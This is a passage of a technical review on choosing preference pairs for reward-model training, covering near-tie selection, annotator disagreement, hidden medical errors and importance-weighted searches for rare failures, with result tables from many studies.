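|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Average grades of winners and losers; which models wrote them | None by rule; only an average over all RewardBench 2 categories |
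| Shen and colleagues | Plots for an artificial example with two features | Average ranking quality on harmlessness prompts |
| Zhao and Jun | A description for the artificial pairs | None; accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together |
| Oh and colleagues | None beyond the rule itself | Collapses in general ability; win rates on harmlessness prompts |
| Melo and colleagues | Number of distinct prompts; a sample batch | None; the task was summarisation |

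Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Melikidze and colleagues give their judge's score on RewardBench 2's safety category, 0.931, but not the scores of the reward models that each rule produced. A rule that improved mathematics at the expense of safety could have the same average as one that did the opposite. Their grading instructions also don't mention harm, so a clear and accurate answer to a dangerous request could receive high grades.

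A reward model can rank answers well on average and still make a disastrous error. Suppose it ranks 500 answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. The rank correlation that Shen and colleagues use would fall only from 1 to 0.988. In their other test, where the model picks the best of 500 answers, it would pick the worst one, but one such prompt among 2,000 would hardly change the average.

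The most relevant result is a proof about random choice in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. It considers a large set of prompts, each with two possible answers. All the prompts are alike except one, which involves a different combination of features. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, random choice almost certainly misses the exception. As a result, the reward model has at least a 98% chance of learning a rule that works for all the common prompts but gets the exception backwards.

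The exception has a true reward gap of 9.2, so it isn't a near-tie, and a judge would almost never get it wrong. APO would ask about it by the second label at the latest, because the common prompts leave the model uncertain about the other combination of features. In this example, pure near-tie selection would find it too. After one correct label on a common prompt, the model predicts a gap of 18.4 for the common prompts and −9.2 for the exception, so the exception's predicted gap is the closest to zero.

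An information-based rule can therefore catch a rare and serious error that random choice would miss, if the prompt is in the pool and its features are unusual. The two painkiller answers with different decimal points do not meet the second condition. Their text is almost identical, so a reward model may give them almost the same features, and the rule would then score the comparison as uninformative. A pure near-tie rule might select the pair, but it would not rank it above thousands of harmless pairs that differ by a comma.

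## Experiments on the quality gap between paired answers

Selection rules differ in more than how close their pairs are, so comparing the rules doesn't isolate the effect of near-ties. Several research teams have tested that effect directly by sorting pairs by reward gap and training on one group of pairs at a time. Some recommend small gaps, some recommend large ones, and some recommend throwing out difficult pairs. Much of this conflict arises because some teams measured the gap before labelling and others after, and because only some allowed a "small" gap to be negative.

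### Small gaps before labelling

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, sorted pairs before anyone labelled them, as a selection rule has to. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 10,000 labelled pairs, then had it write eight answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. From the 28 pairs for each prompt, they kept the one with the smallest gap in implied score, the one with the largest, or a random one. In a second test, they took one random pair per prompt and kept only the pairs with the smallest or largest gaps across all prompts.

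In both tests, training on the pairs with the smallest gaps produced the best model, and training on those with the largest gaps produced the worst. In the second test, training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps worked better than training on all 20,000. Over three further rounds of labelling and training, selecting small-gap pairs kept improving the model, while selecting pairs at random eventually made it worse.

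The experimental conditions favored near-ties in two ways. PairRM, a fixed model that compares two answers, supplied every label, so the labels on close pairs were consistent, whereas human labels might have been close to random. The implied gap was also a poor guide to PairRM's preferences, predicting the winner in about 55% of the small-gap pairs and only 63% of the large-gap pairs. Many small-gap pairs may therefore have had a clear winner under PairRM and been close only in the estimate of a model that had not yet learned to rank them.

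Yang and colleagues also used PairRM to evaluate the trained models, with GPT-4 as a second evaluator. They treated every label as equally costly, though they acknowledge that some pairs are harder for people to judge.

### Near-ties after labelling

A gap near zero means something different once the reward model has trained on the label. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data and averaged their gaps for each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average gap, meaning that the answer the human labeler rejected scored higher on average, even though the models had trained on those labels.

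They then divided the pairs into ten equal groups by gap and trained a new reward model on each group alone. The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on validation pairs. Those trained on the next two groups, with gaps around zero, were right about half the time. Those trained on the other six groups did much better, although the group with the largest gaps did not produce the best model.

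Labels on those near-ties were therefore almost worthless, probably because they were nearly random. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 54% of validation pairs with gaps near zero, compared with 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps and 16% of the 500 with the lowest.

This is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues. Before labelling, the pairs with a small estimated gap include some like pair B, where one answer is clearly better but the developer doesn't know which. Training the reward models on the labels settles which answer is better in many of these pairs, so their estimated gaps are no longer small. The pairs that remain near zero are mostly real ties, or pairs whose labels don't fit the pattern of the others.

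Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, ran a similar test on a language model, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time. The pairs came from three datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's dialogues, and UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with scored answers from many models. They measured the gap with a separate reward model and with the implied scores of a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs. The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

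| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Reward model's gap: most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward model's gap: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Reward model's gap: most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implied gap: most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implied gap: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implied gap: most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
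| Both gaps combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with a near-zero quality gap did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons. Three of the differences could be due to chance, since the first two datasets had only 400 test prompts each. UltraFeedback's labels come from automatic scores, so inconsistent human judges can't explain the poor result there.

Pairs with strongly negative gaps were the most damaging. The model learned them as quickly as the strongly positive ones, but it learned the opposite preferences from them. This limits the use of large gaps as a selection rule, because a developer can't tell before collecting the label whether a large gap will be positive or negative.

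Deng and colleagues explain the advantage of large gaps by noting that noise shrinks the gaps a reward model learns. Suppose one answer is better by a gap of 2, so that judges should choose it 88% of the time, but random errors flip a fifth of the labels. That answer then wins only 73% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1. Selecting pairs with large gaps counteracts this shrinkage because noise rarely reverses them, and because the selection tends to favor pairs whose gaps the noise exaggerated.

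The two ways of measuring the gap often disagreed, and neither was reliable alone. On the Reddit summaries, pairs with the largest implied gaps did worse than random pairs. The combined method turns each gap into a probability that the label is correct and then multiplies the evidence:

$$P(\text{label correct}) = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two estimates of 90% combine to 99%, while estimates of 90% and 10% combine to 50%. In a larger test, Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The model's length-corrected win rate on the preference test AlpacaEval 2 was 19.5% with pairs chosen by the combined method, 12.3% with random pairs and 17.3% with the full dataset. All the pairs already had labels, so the method saved training time but not labelling effort.

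### When "difficult" means a confident error

Two other studies from 2025 give opposite advice about difficult pairs, although they rank pairs in much the same way. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the 10% of labelled pairs with the smallest implied gaps. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend removing pairs with a high validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a label it has not trained on:

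$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{judge's choice}) = \ln(1 + e^{-\text{gap}})$$

The loss is 0.02 at a gap of +4, 0.69 at a tie and 4.02 at a gap of −4. A pair that is difficult by this measure may be a near-tie, but the most difficult pairs are those where the model confidently disagrees with the label.

Qi and colleagues describe their selected pairs as boundary cases, on which the model is unsure. They argue that a tie causes the largest training update, but this is true only if no gap is negative, because a label that contradicts a confident prediction causes a larger update. They rank pairs by the signed gap, smallest first, so a gap of −4 comes before a gap of zero. If both groups used the same model to measure the gap, Qi and colleagues would start by keeping the pairs that Gao and colleagues would discard first.

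Both groups nevertheless report improvements. Qi and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma-2-2B on four datasets. Models trained on their selected tenth of the pairs scored 0.013 to 0.040 higher in accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, than models trained on a random tenth. The selected pairs had longer answers than average. On the one dataset where they tested the effect of length, choosing the longest pairs gave about a quarter of the advantage over random choice. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, their method beat random choice by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction.

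Gao and colleagues report a larger effect. Removing the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. The lower figures come from another team's DPO runs on the full dataset, but in Gao and colleagues' own controlled comparisons, all four models also did better without the difficult pairs.

Qi and colleagues tested a version of this method with less success. Their reward models were only 0.004 to 0.018 more accurate than those trained on random pairs, and after DPO fine-tuning the method did no better than random selection on the length-corrected win rate. But they kept only the easiest 10% of pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues kept 50% and warned that too small a share leaves only the simplest examples. Gao and colleagues also measured gaps with copies of the model they were training, each tuned on half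 of the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues used a model that had already been through preference training elsewhere. When such a model ranks a pair differently from its label, the label may reflect a preference that the new model still needs to learn.

The most extreme pairs may still be harmful. When Qi and colleagues selected 5% of one dataset instead of 10%, accuracy fell from 0.706 to 0.628. Deng and colleagues' results on negative gaps would predict such a fall, although halving the data probably accounts for some of it.

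The difficult pairs include correctly labelled examples as well as probable labelling errors. One of the hardest examples that Gao and colleagues print asks for punctuation in a short title. Its label is probably wrong, because it favours an answer that adds a rambling travel description over one that simply punctuates the title. Less extreme examples had correct labels but required long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Larger models also benefited from more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, which would be surprising if the difficult pairs were all mistakes.

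This mixture may also explain why reversing labels worked in one study and not in another. Wang and colleagues reversed the lowest 20% of labels, on which their reward models disagreed with the judges, and those pairs became useful. Gao and colleagues reversed the hardest 40% and saw no benefit. The larger share probably included more near-ties, where reversing a label does not improve it, and more correct labels, which reversal would make wrong.

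### Direction matters as well as size

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, directly controlled the contrast between answers. In one experiment, they took a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer and trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. The average rose to 81.1, and in some answers nearly every word became a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average barely changed, to 6.1.

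One extra heading is a small difference, but every label went to the answer that had it. This resembles the case of OpenAI's goblins, in which a slight but consistent preference spread through a model's answers. A model can therefore learn a great deal from near-ties if the same small difference decides many labels.

For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and paired each with every smaller one. They assumed the larger model's answer was better. This gave 21 datasets, which they used to train Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet had preference training. GPT-4o graded 10,000 sampled answers from each Qwen model on a scale of 1 to 5.

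The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose with the average difference in grades between paired answers, up to a difference of about 0.55, and then levelled off. In the trial by Melikidze and colleagues, however, rules that sought large differences chose pairs with much wider gaps and outperformed random choice.

Training on two of the datasets made Tülu 3 worse. Both datasets paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from one of the next two largest models, so both answers in a pair were usually better than Tülu 3 could write. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to produce either kind of answer.

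The labels did not have to be accurate on every pair. In the dataset that paired answers from the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models, GPT-4o's labels differed from the size-based labels on about a fifth of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels. Errors in different directions may largely cancel out, while the consistent differences between the two models add up.

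Developers can also keep every pair and add information about how clear each preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests this for reward models on MultiPref, a public dataset of text preferences. Using agreement between annotators to measure clarity raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and matched the ordinary result with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes at least two judgements per pair, so the saving in labels may be smaller or disappear.

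### Large gaps and serious failures

Two answers can differ greatly in quality even when both are harmless. In one of the easiest pairs that Gao and colleagues found, a user asks for spaces between the words of a sentence about car roof railings. One answer adds the spaces, while the other describes giggling and twirling and explains what roof railings are. The first answer is obviously better, but nobody would be harmed if the system chose the second.

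Wang and colleagues give a higher-stakes example in which a user asks for a singer's home address. One answer refuses and the other supplies an address. The average gap is 9.16 in favour of refusing. In one of their near-ties, with a gap of 0.003, a user asks for a running plan, and the two answers are nearly identical questions about what the user wants.

An information score would rank the running pair higher. The ten reward models disagreed more about the address pair, with a standard deviation of 0.99 compared with 0.22 for the running pair, but the approximate information gain, ½·p(1−p)·v, is 0.006 for the running pair and 0.00005 for the address pair. The address pair's low score is reasonable here, but it would be just as low if the reward models had confidently learned the opposite preference.

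Geng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a better average can accompany a more dangerous model. They tested their models on requests that were plainly unsafe and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Higher scores are better in every column:

| Training data for Tülu 3 | Average of 11 benchmarks | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
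| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Each time the benchmark average rose, resistance to jailbreaks fell. A developer who chose the training data by the benchmark average would have picked the model that was easiest to jailbreak. The test of plainly unsafe requests would not have revealed the problem either, because refusal rates barely changed.

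Geng and colleagues point out that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion one. Its answers were better overall, but training on the contrast between the two may have made Tülu 3 less safe. This can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one and training on that contrast also made Tülu 3 less safe. The team suspects that the prompts, which all the datasets shared, did not bring out useful differences in safety.

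Selecting pairs can also improve accuracy on safety while reducing it elsewhere. On all four of Qi and colleagues' main datasets, reward models trained on the selected tenth were more accurate on RewardBench's safety questions than those trained on a random tenth or on the full data. On one dataset, safety accuracy was 0.845 with the selected pairs and 0.801 with the full data, but reasoning accuracy was only 0.614, compared with 0.835. The overall scores, 0.759 and 0.781, do not show how large these differences were. The safety figure is also an average, so it does not distinguish minor errors from disastrous ones.

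Removing difficult pairs can weaken specific skills. Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on grade-school mathematics when the hardest half of the data was removed, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to correct answers in the wrong format and part to the loss of mathematical examples. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

The same filter could remove a label that matters for safety. Suppose a doctor compares the two painkiller answers and correctly marks the one with the misplaced decimal point as worse. Models that haven't learned how much the decimal point matters will predict this label poorly, so the pair may fall in the difficult half. The developer would then discard a correct and expensive label along with the incorrect ones.

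## Annotation records: what near-ties contain

Some near-ties are harmless, and others resemble the two painkiller answers. Records of human labelling are the natural place to check how common each kind is.

### How judges label close pairs

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, covers more than a million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and stated how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model agreed with the annotators on unseen pairs of its own type.

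| Annotator's stated preference | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 80.7 |
| Better | 76.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| All pairs | 64.5 | 63.2 |

On the closest pairs, the reward models did little better than guessing, and annotators also agreed with each other less on similar answers. Close pairs were also common, since an overall accuracy of 64.5% on safety is possible only if at least 56% of the pairs fell into the two weakest categories. A developer can therefore collect many near-ties without selecting for them.

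The weakest category mixes two situations. "Negligibly better" means the answers are almost equally good, while "unsure" may mean the annotator could not tell which was better.

Some of the randomness comes from people contradicting their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

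On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare language models and can declare a tie, ties are most common between closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for model pairs whose remaining votes were split almost evenly. Tie rates also vary by annotator, from 0% to 25.7% in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements. Annotators who called more ties in that study agreed less with the consensus, and they probably called some ties where other annotators could see a difference.

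*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes ties, where the judges are all indifferent, from disagreements, where the judges have real preferences that conflict. If every judge has to pick a winner, both can produce an even split.

### Differences of style

One of that paper's examples is a request for five blue cocktails. One answer starts with the first recipe, and the other opens with a remark about how much fun blue cocktails are. Two annotators preferred different answers, and following either preference would do no harm.

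Such disputes are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two public datasets with several judgements per pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs in MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and 24% in HelpSteer2 (about 12,000), not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset to build a list of causes, then checked it on 50 more from each. A dispute could have several causes.

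| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

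Matters of style account for the largest share of disputes in both datasets. These figures don't cover all near-ties, because the researchers excluded pairs on which judges were indifferent.

A small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses often fails to show that annotators strongly disagreed about them. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that a disputed pair has a smaller gap than an undisputed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Six kinds of ordinary reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49. One model trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they disagreed and 0.86 where most called a tie. Models trained to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average scored higher, between 0.55 and 0.65.

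The selection rule may therefore not treat a pair that divides people evenly as a near-tie. If the reward model does learn that opinion is split, a rule based on predictive entropy keeps selecting the pair, while one based on information gain drops it as label noise.

Another label from the same pool of judges adds one more vote, which is useful if the developer wants to know which style is more popular. An expert is unlikely to help, because how to introduce a cocktail is a matter of taste. A written default, such as "keep answers short unless the user asks for detail", would settle many such pairs at once, and a reward model that takes the user's preferred style as an input could serve users who prefer either one.

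### Two harmful answers

In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset, workers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then picked the less harmful of two. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the chosen answers. They judged 43.7% to be harmful, because the model had carried out the dangerous request or expressed harmful opinions about minorities. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a proper answer, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 11.8% were what a developer would want, such as a refusal on safety grounds. In Llama 2's safety data, both answers were unsafe in 35% of pairs. Neither dataset reports the reward gap between the two answers, and some of these pairs must be easy choices between a bad answer and a far worse one.

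A comparison cannot record that both answers are unacceptable. A gap-based rule treats two dangerous answers with a gap of 0.1 the same as two excellent answers with that gap.

When both answers to a serious prompt are equally harmful, ranking them matters little because the harm is the same whichever is ranked higher. The system should learn to give neither answer, but the pair doesn't include a safe alternative it could learn that from.

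More comparisons of the same two answers would therefore add little, but it would be more useful to ask the same judges whether each answer is safe. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a large safety dataset, crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Guessing would give about 50% agreement on each. A developer could also add a clear refusal to the candidate pool and have judges compare it with one of the harmful answers. The gap between those two answers would be large, so a rule that favors near-ties would be unlikely to select the pair.

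A safe-or-unsafe label still doesn't record severity. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the dataset contains prompts about violent crime as well as a question about what someone might write in alphabet soup, and it gives them equal weight.

### Disputes over values and refusals

One MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other listed methods. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and the choice affects how the system treats every similar request.

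How often such disputes arise depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals caused many more of its disputes than of HelpSteer2's.

An AI judge may settle these disputes without anyone having chosen a policy. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge the MultiPref disputes over whether to comply or refuse, and it picked the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

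Disagreement about safety does not always come from values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, analysed 350 conversations, each of which 123 people had rated as safe or unsafe. They fitted simple rules to each person's ratings and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. This suggested three causes, each with its own remedy:

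- Some raters misunderstood the task. They marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the model answered safely. Better instructions and quality control would help here.
- Some raters filled a gap in the policy. They considered it unsafe for a model to change the subject instead of openly refusing, while the experts accepted this. A more precise policy would help.
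- Some groups had different priorities. College-educated raters considered an answer that suggested tea for a cough unsafe, and raters with less education did not. The developer has to decide whose view to follow, or how to accommodate both.

The group differences are descriptive, and Oesterling and colleagues warn against using them to predict what any individual thinks. They also object to settling every disagreement by majority vote, which can erase a minority's concern. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) suggests that apparent noise among annotators may be an essential safety signal, because demographic groups judge harm differently.

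A majority vote from only a few judges is unstable. If 40% of people consider an answer unsafe, a panel of three will vote "unsafe" about 35% of the time. Collecting more labels would measure the split more precisely, but it wouldn't settle what the system should do about it.

A written policy reduces this kind of disagreement but does not remove it. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, annotators saw the relevant rule beside each item and judged whether the item broke it. Their judgements matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time for model responses, which the researchers had written to fall close to the policy's boundary. A language model produced the benchmark's labels, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes.

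### Flaws the judge cannot see

The painkiller example has a close real counterpart. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI-written answers to medical questions and inserted one error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. In one case, they multiplied a safe dose by a hundred. An AI grader scored both versions against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and failed to distinguish the safe dose from the dangerous one.

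Across three medical benchmarks, equal scores were the most common result. The best benchmark reached only 0.599 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that the reviewers agreed on most and the rubrics caught least. The rubrics worked best when they named the exact fact that the error had changed, which is hard to anticipate for every possible dose.

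These judges were AI models following a checklist, but people also miss flaws. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked 94 members of the public to rate AI answers to people in distress. Two clinically trained raters had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, in which the model adopts the user's version of events or blames the people the user blames. The public raters were asked to look for such behaviour, and about three of them saw each answer. Their majority vote found 18 of the 30 instances.

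The same people rated answers written in the style of a friend and of a therapist as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, although the friend-style answers contained more endorsement. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harms anyone, and the two trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement.

The position of a flaw may matter too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded which parts of each answer people read, and found that they tended to skip the later part, especially in the answer they rejected. Skipping had no clear link with disagreement in that study, but annotators could easily miss a warning or an error in the last paragraph.

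A selection rule can treat flaws like these quite differently. Information gain is likely to skip the painkiller answers from the start because they are nearly identical. A friend's answer and a therapist's answer share few sentences, so the rule may well select them while the reward models' predictions still differ. If the public then splits evenly, the reward models learn that the gap is close to zero, and information gain drops the pair as settled, which more labels from the same public would not change.

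An expert who knows what to look for can help, but experts don't all agree. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts had judged every pair. The two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. An AI judge is a poor substitute for the experts, since all three that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts.

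Doctors disagree less often when they answer a yes-or-no question, but still quite a lot. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) covers 29,511 cases in which doctors judged whether an AI answer met a medical criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The rate was 13.2% when nothing was uncertain, 13.4% when there was real medical uncertainty, and 28.0% when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Adding the patient's age or medication to the prompt may therefore be more useful than adding a third doctor, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

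What the expert is asked also matters. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, studied 5,168 comparisons in which a clinician chose the better answer and rated both for harmlessness. The clinician rated the preferred answer no safer than the other in 46% of comparisons, and less safe in 4%. Many of the equal ratings may come from pairs in which both answers were perfectly safe. In the 4%, a developer who kept only the preference would train the system towards the answer the clinician rated more harmful.

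Checking claims against search results can find some errors without an expert. Farrow and colleagues had a program check each claim in 380 pairs with equal rubric scores, and it flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, so a person would still have to sort real errors from false alarms. Still, the check gives a developer a reason to look at a pair that the reward model scores as tied.

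### How far "trivial" holds

Near-ties that differ only in style are low-stakes, and style is the most common source of disagreement in general-purpose data. When two answers are equally harmful, their ranking is low-stakes, but the prompt that produced them is not. Disputes over when to refuse and answers with a hidden dosage error are not low-stakes either.

None of these studies measures what share of near-ties is high-stakes. Doing so would require specialists to rate how much harm a wrong ranking would do for each pair in a sample of near-ties. Elhassan and colleagues' data come closest because they combine preferences with harmlessness ratings, but the published results do not separate close pairs from clear ones. *Llama 2* reports how strong each preference was but does not rate the harm of getting it wrong.

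Near-ties would not be safe to ignore even if we knew that almost all of them were trivial. If 999 near-ties each had stakes of 1 and one had stakes of 1,000, then 99.9% would be trivial, but the remaining pair would account for about half of the total harm at stake.

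## Studies of searching for serious failures and training on them

Finding rare failures by labelling random answers takes many labels. If one answer in 10,000 is a serious failure, a random sample of 10,000 answers contains one on average, but 37% of samples that size contain none. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 30,000 labels. As a rule of thumb, the number of labels needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the failure rate, so a failure that occurs once in a million answers requires about three million.

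A selection rule can reduce the number of labels, but if one answer in 10,000 is a failure, its pool still needs about 30,000 answers to be likely to contain one. If a developer instead reserves 1,000 labels for red-teaming and 20% of the labeled answers are failures, that gives 200 failures. Labeling random answers would take two million labels on average to find as many.

### Correcting for the search

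Those 200 failures give a distorted picture of how often the system fails. If the developer adds the 1,000 red-teaming labels to 9,000 random ones, about 2% of all the labels are failures, which is 200 times the true rate. The standard correction, importance weighting, gives an input less weight the more the search favoured it:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of the input in ordinary use}}{\text{probability of the input in the search}}$$

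The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by the number of search labels. Suppose the red-teamers drew their 1,000 prompts at random from questions about children's medicines, which make up 0.05% of ordinary use. The search made each of these prompts 2,000 times as common as it is in ordinary use, so each label has a weight of 1/2,000. The weights of the 200 failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 labels gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000.

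This estimate covers only inputs that the search could have drawn. The 9,000 random labels cover everything else, but even if they contain no failures, the failure rate outside children's medicines could be as high as one in 3,000 (at 95% confidence). The developer has measured the risk from children's medicines well, but the risk from everything else could be more than three times as large.

Failures found by human red-teamers are also hard to weight, because nobody knows how likely a person was to think of a particular prompt. The developer can instead count how often similar prompts occur in real traffic and weight the failures by that frequency.

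The weights are meant for estimating rates, and using them in training would defeat the purpose of the search. At a weight of 1/2,000, all 200 failures together would count as a tenth of one ordinary label. If each failure does 1,000 times the harm of an ordinary error, multiplying the weights by 1,000 raises the total to 100 ordinary labels.

A reward model that compares two answers to the same prompt does not, in principle, need to know how common the prompt is, so the developer can train it on the failures at full weight. A classifier that predicts whether an answer is harmful does absorb the failure rate of its training data. The developer can correct its predictions afterwards:

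$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{predicted odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of failure in use}}{\text{odds of failure in the training data}}$$

If failures make up 2% of the training data but 0.01% of ordinary use, a predicted failure probability of 50% adjusts to about 0.5% in ordinary use. This assumes that failures in the training data resemble those in ordinary use.

### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

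In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared random testing with searching for failures on two simulated tasks: driving without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid upright. The finished systems failed too rarely to train a failure predictor, so the researchers trained one on the failures of earlier, weaker versions. To search, they drew many starting situations and ran the system only on the one with the highest predicted risk.

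The table shows how many test runs each approach needed to find a first failure and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The first-failure figures are medians over five systems.

| Task | First failure, random | First failure, search | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

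Training the humanoid system took fewer than 300,000 runs, but a developer would have needed more than 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it fail even once. With fewer tests, the developer could easily have concluded that it never fell.

Measuring the humanoid's failure rate took about 450 times as many runs as finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover all the situations in which the system fails, while a search can stop at the first failure. Uesato and colleagues therefore sampled situations for the estimates in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk, which kept some safer-looking ones in the sample.

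They also tried replaying the situations that had caused failures during training. On the humanoid task, this usually found a failure after about 10,000 runs, but it found none for one system, which had learned to handle the replayed situations but still failed in others. The learned predictor has a similar weakness, since it works only if the weaker versions fail in ways related to how the final version fails.

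Researchers have since adapted these methods to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and reweighting the results. For a given prompt, 500 samples were enough to estimate a harm probability of around one in 10,000. The same number of ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

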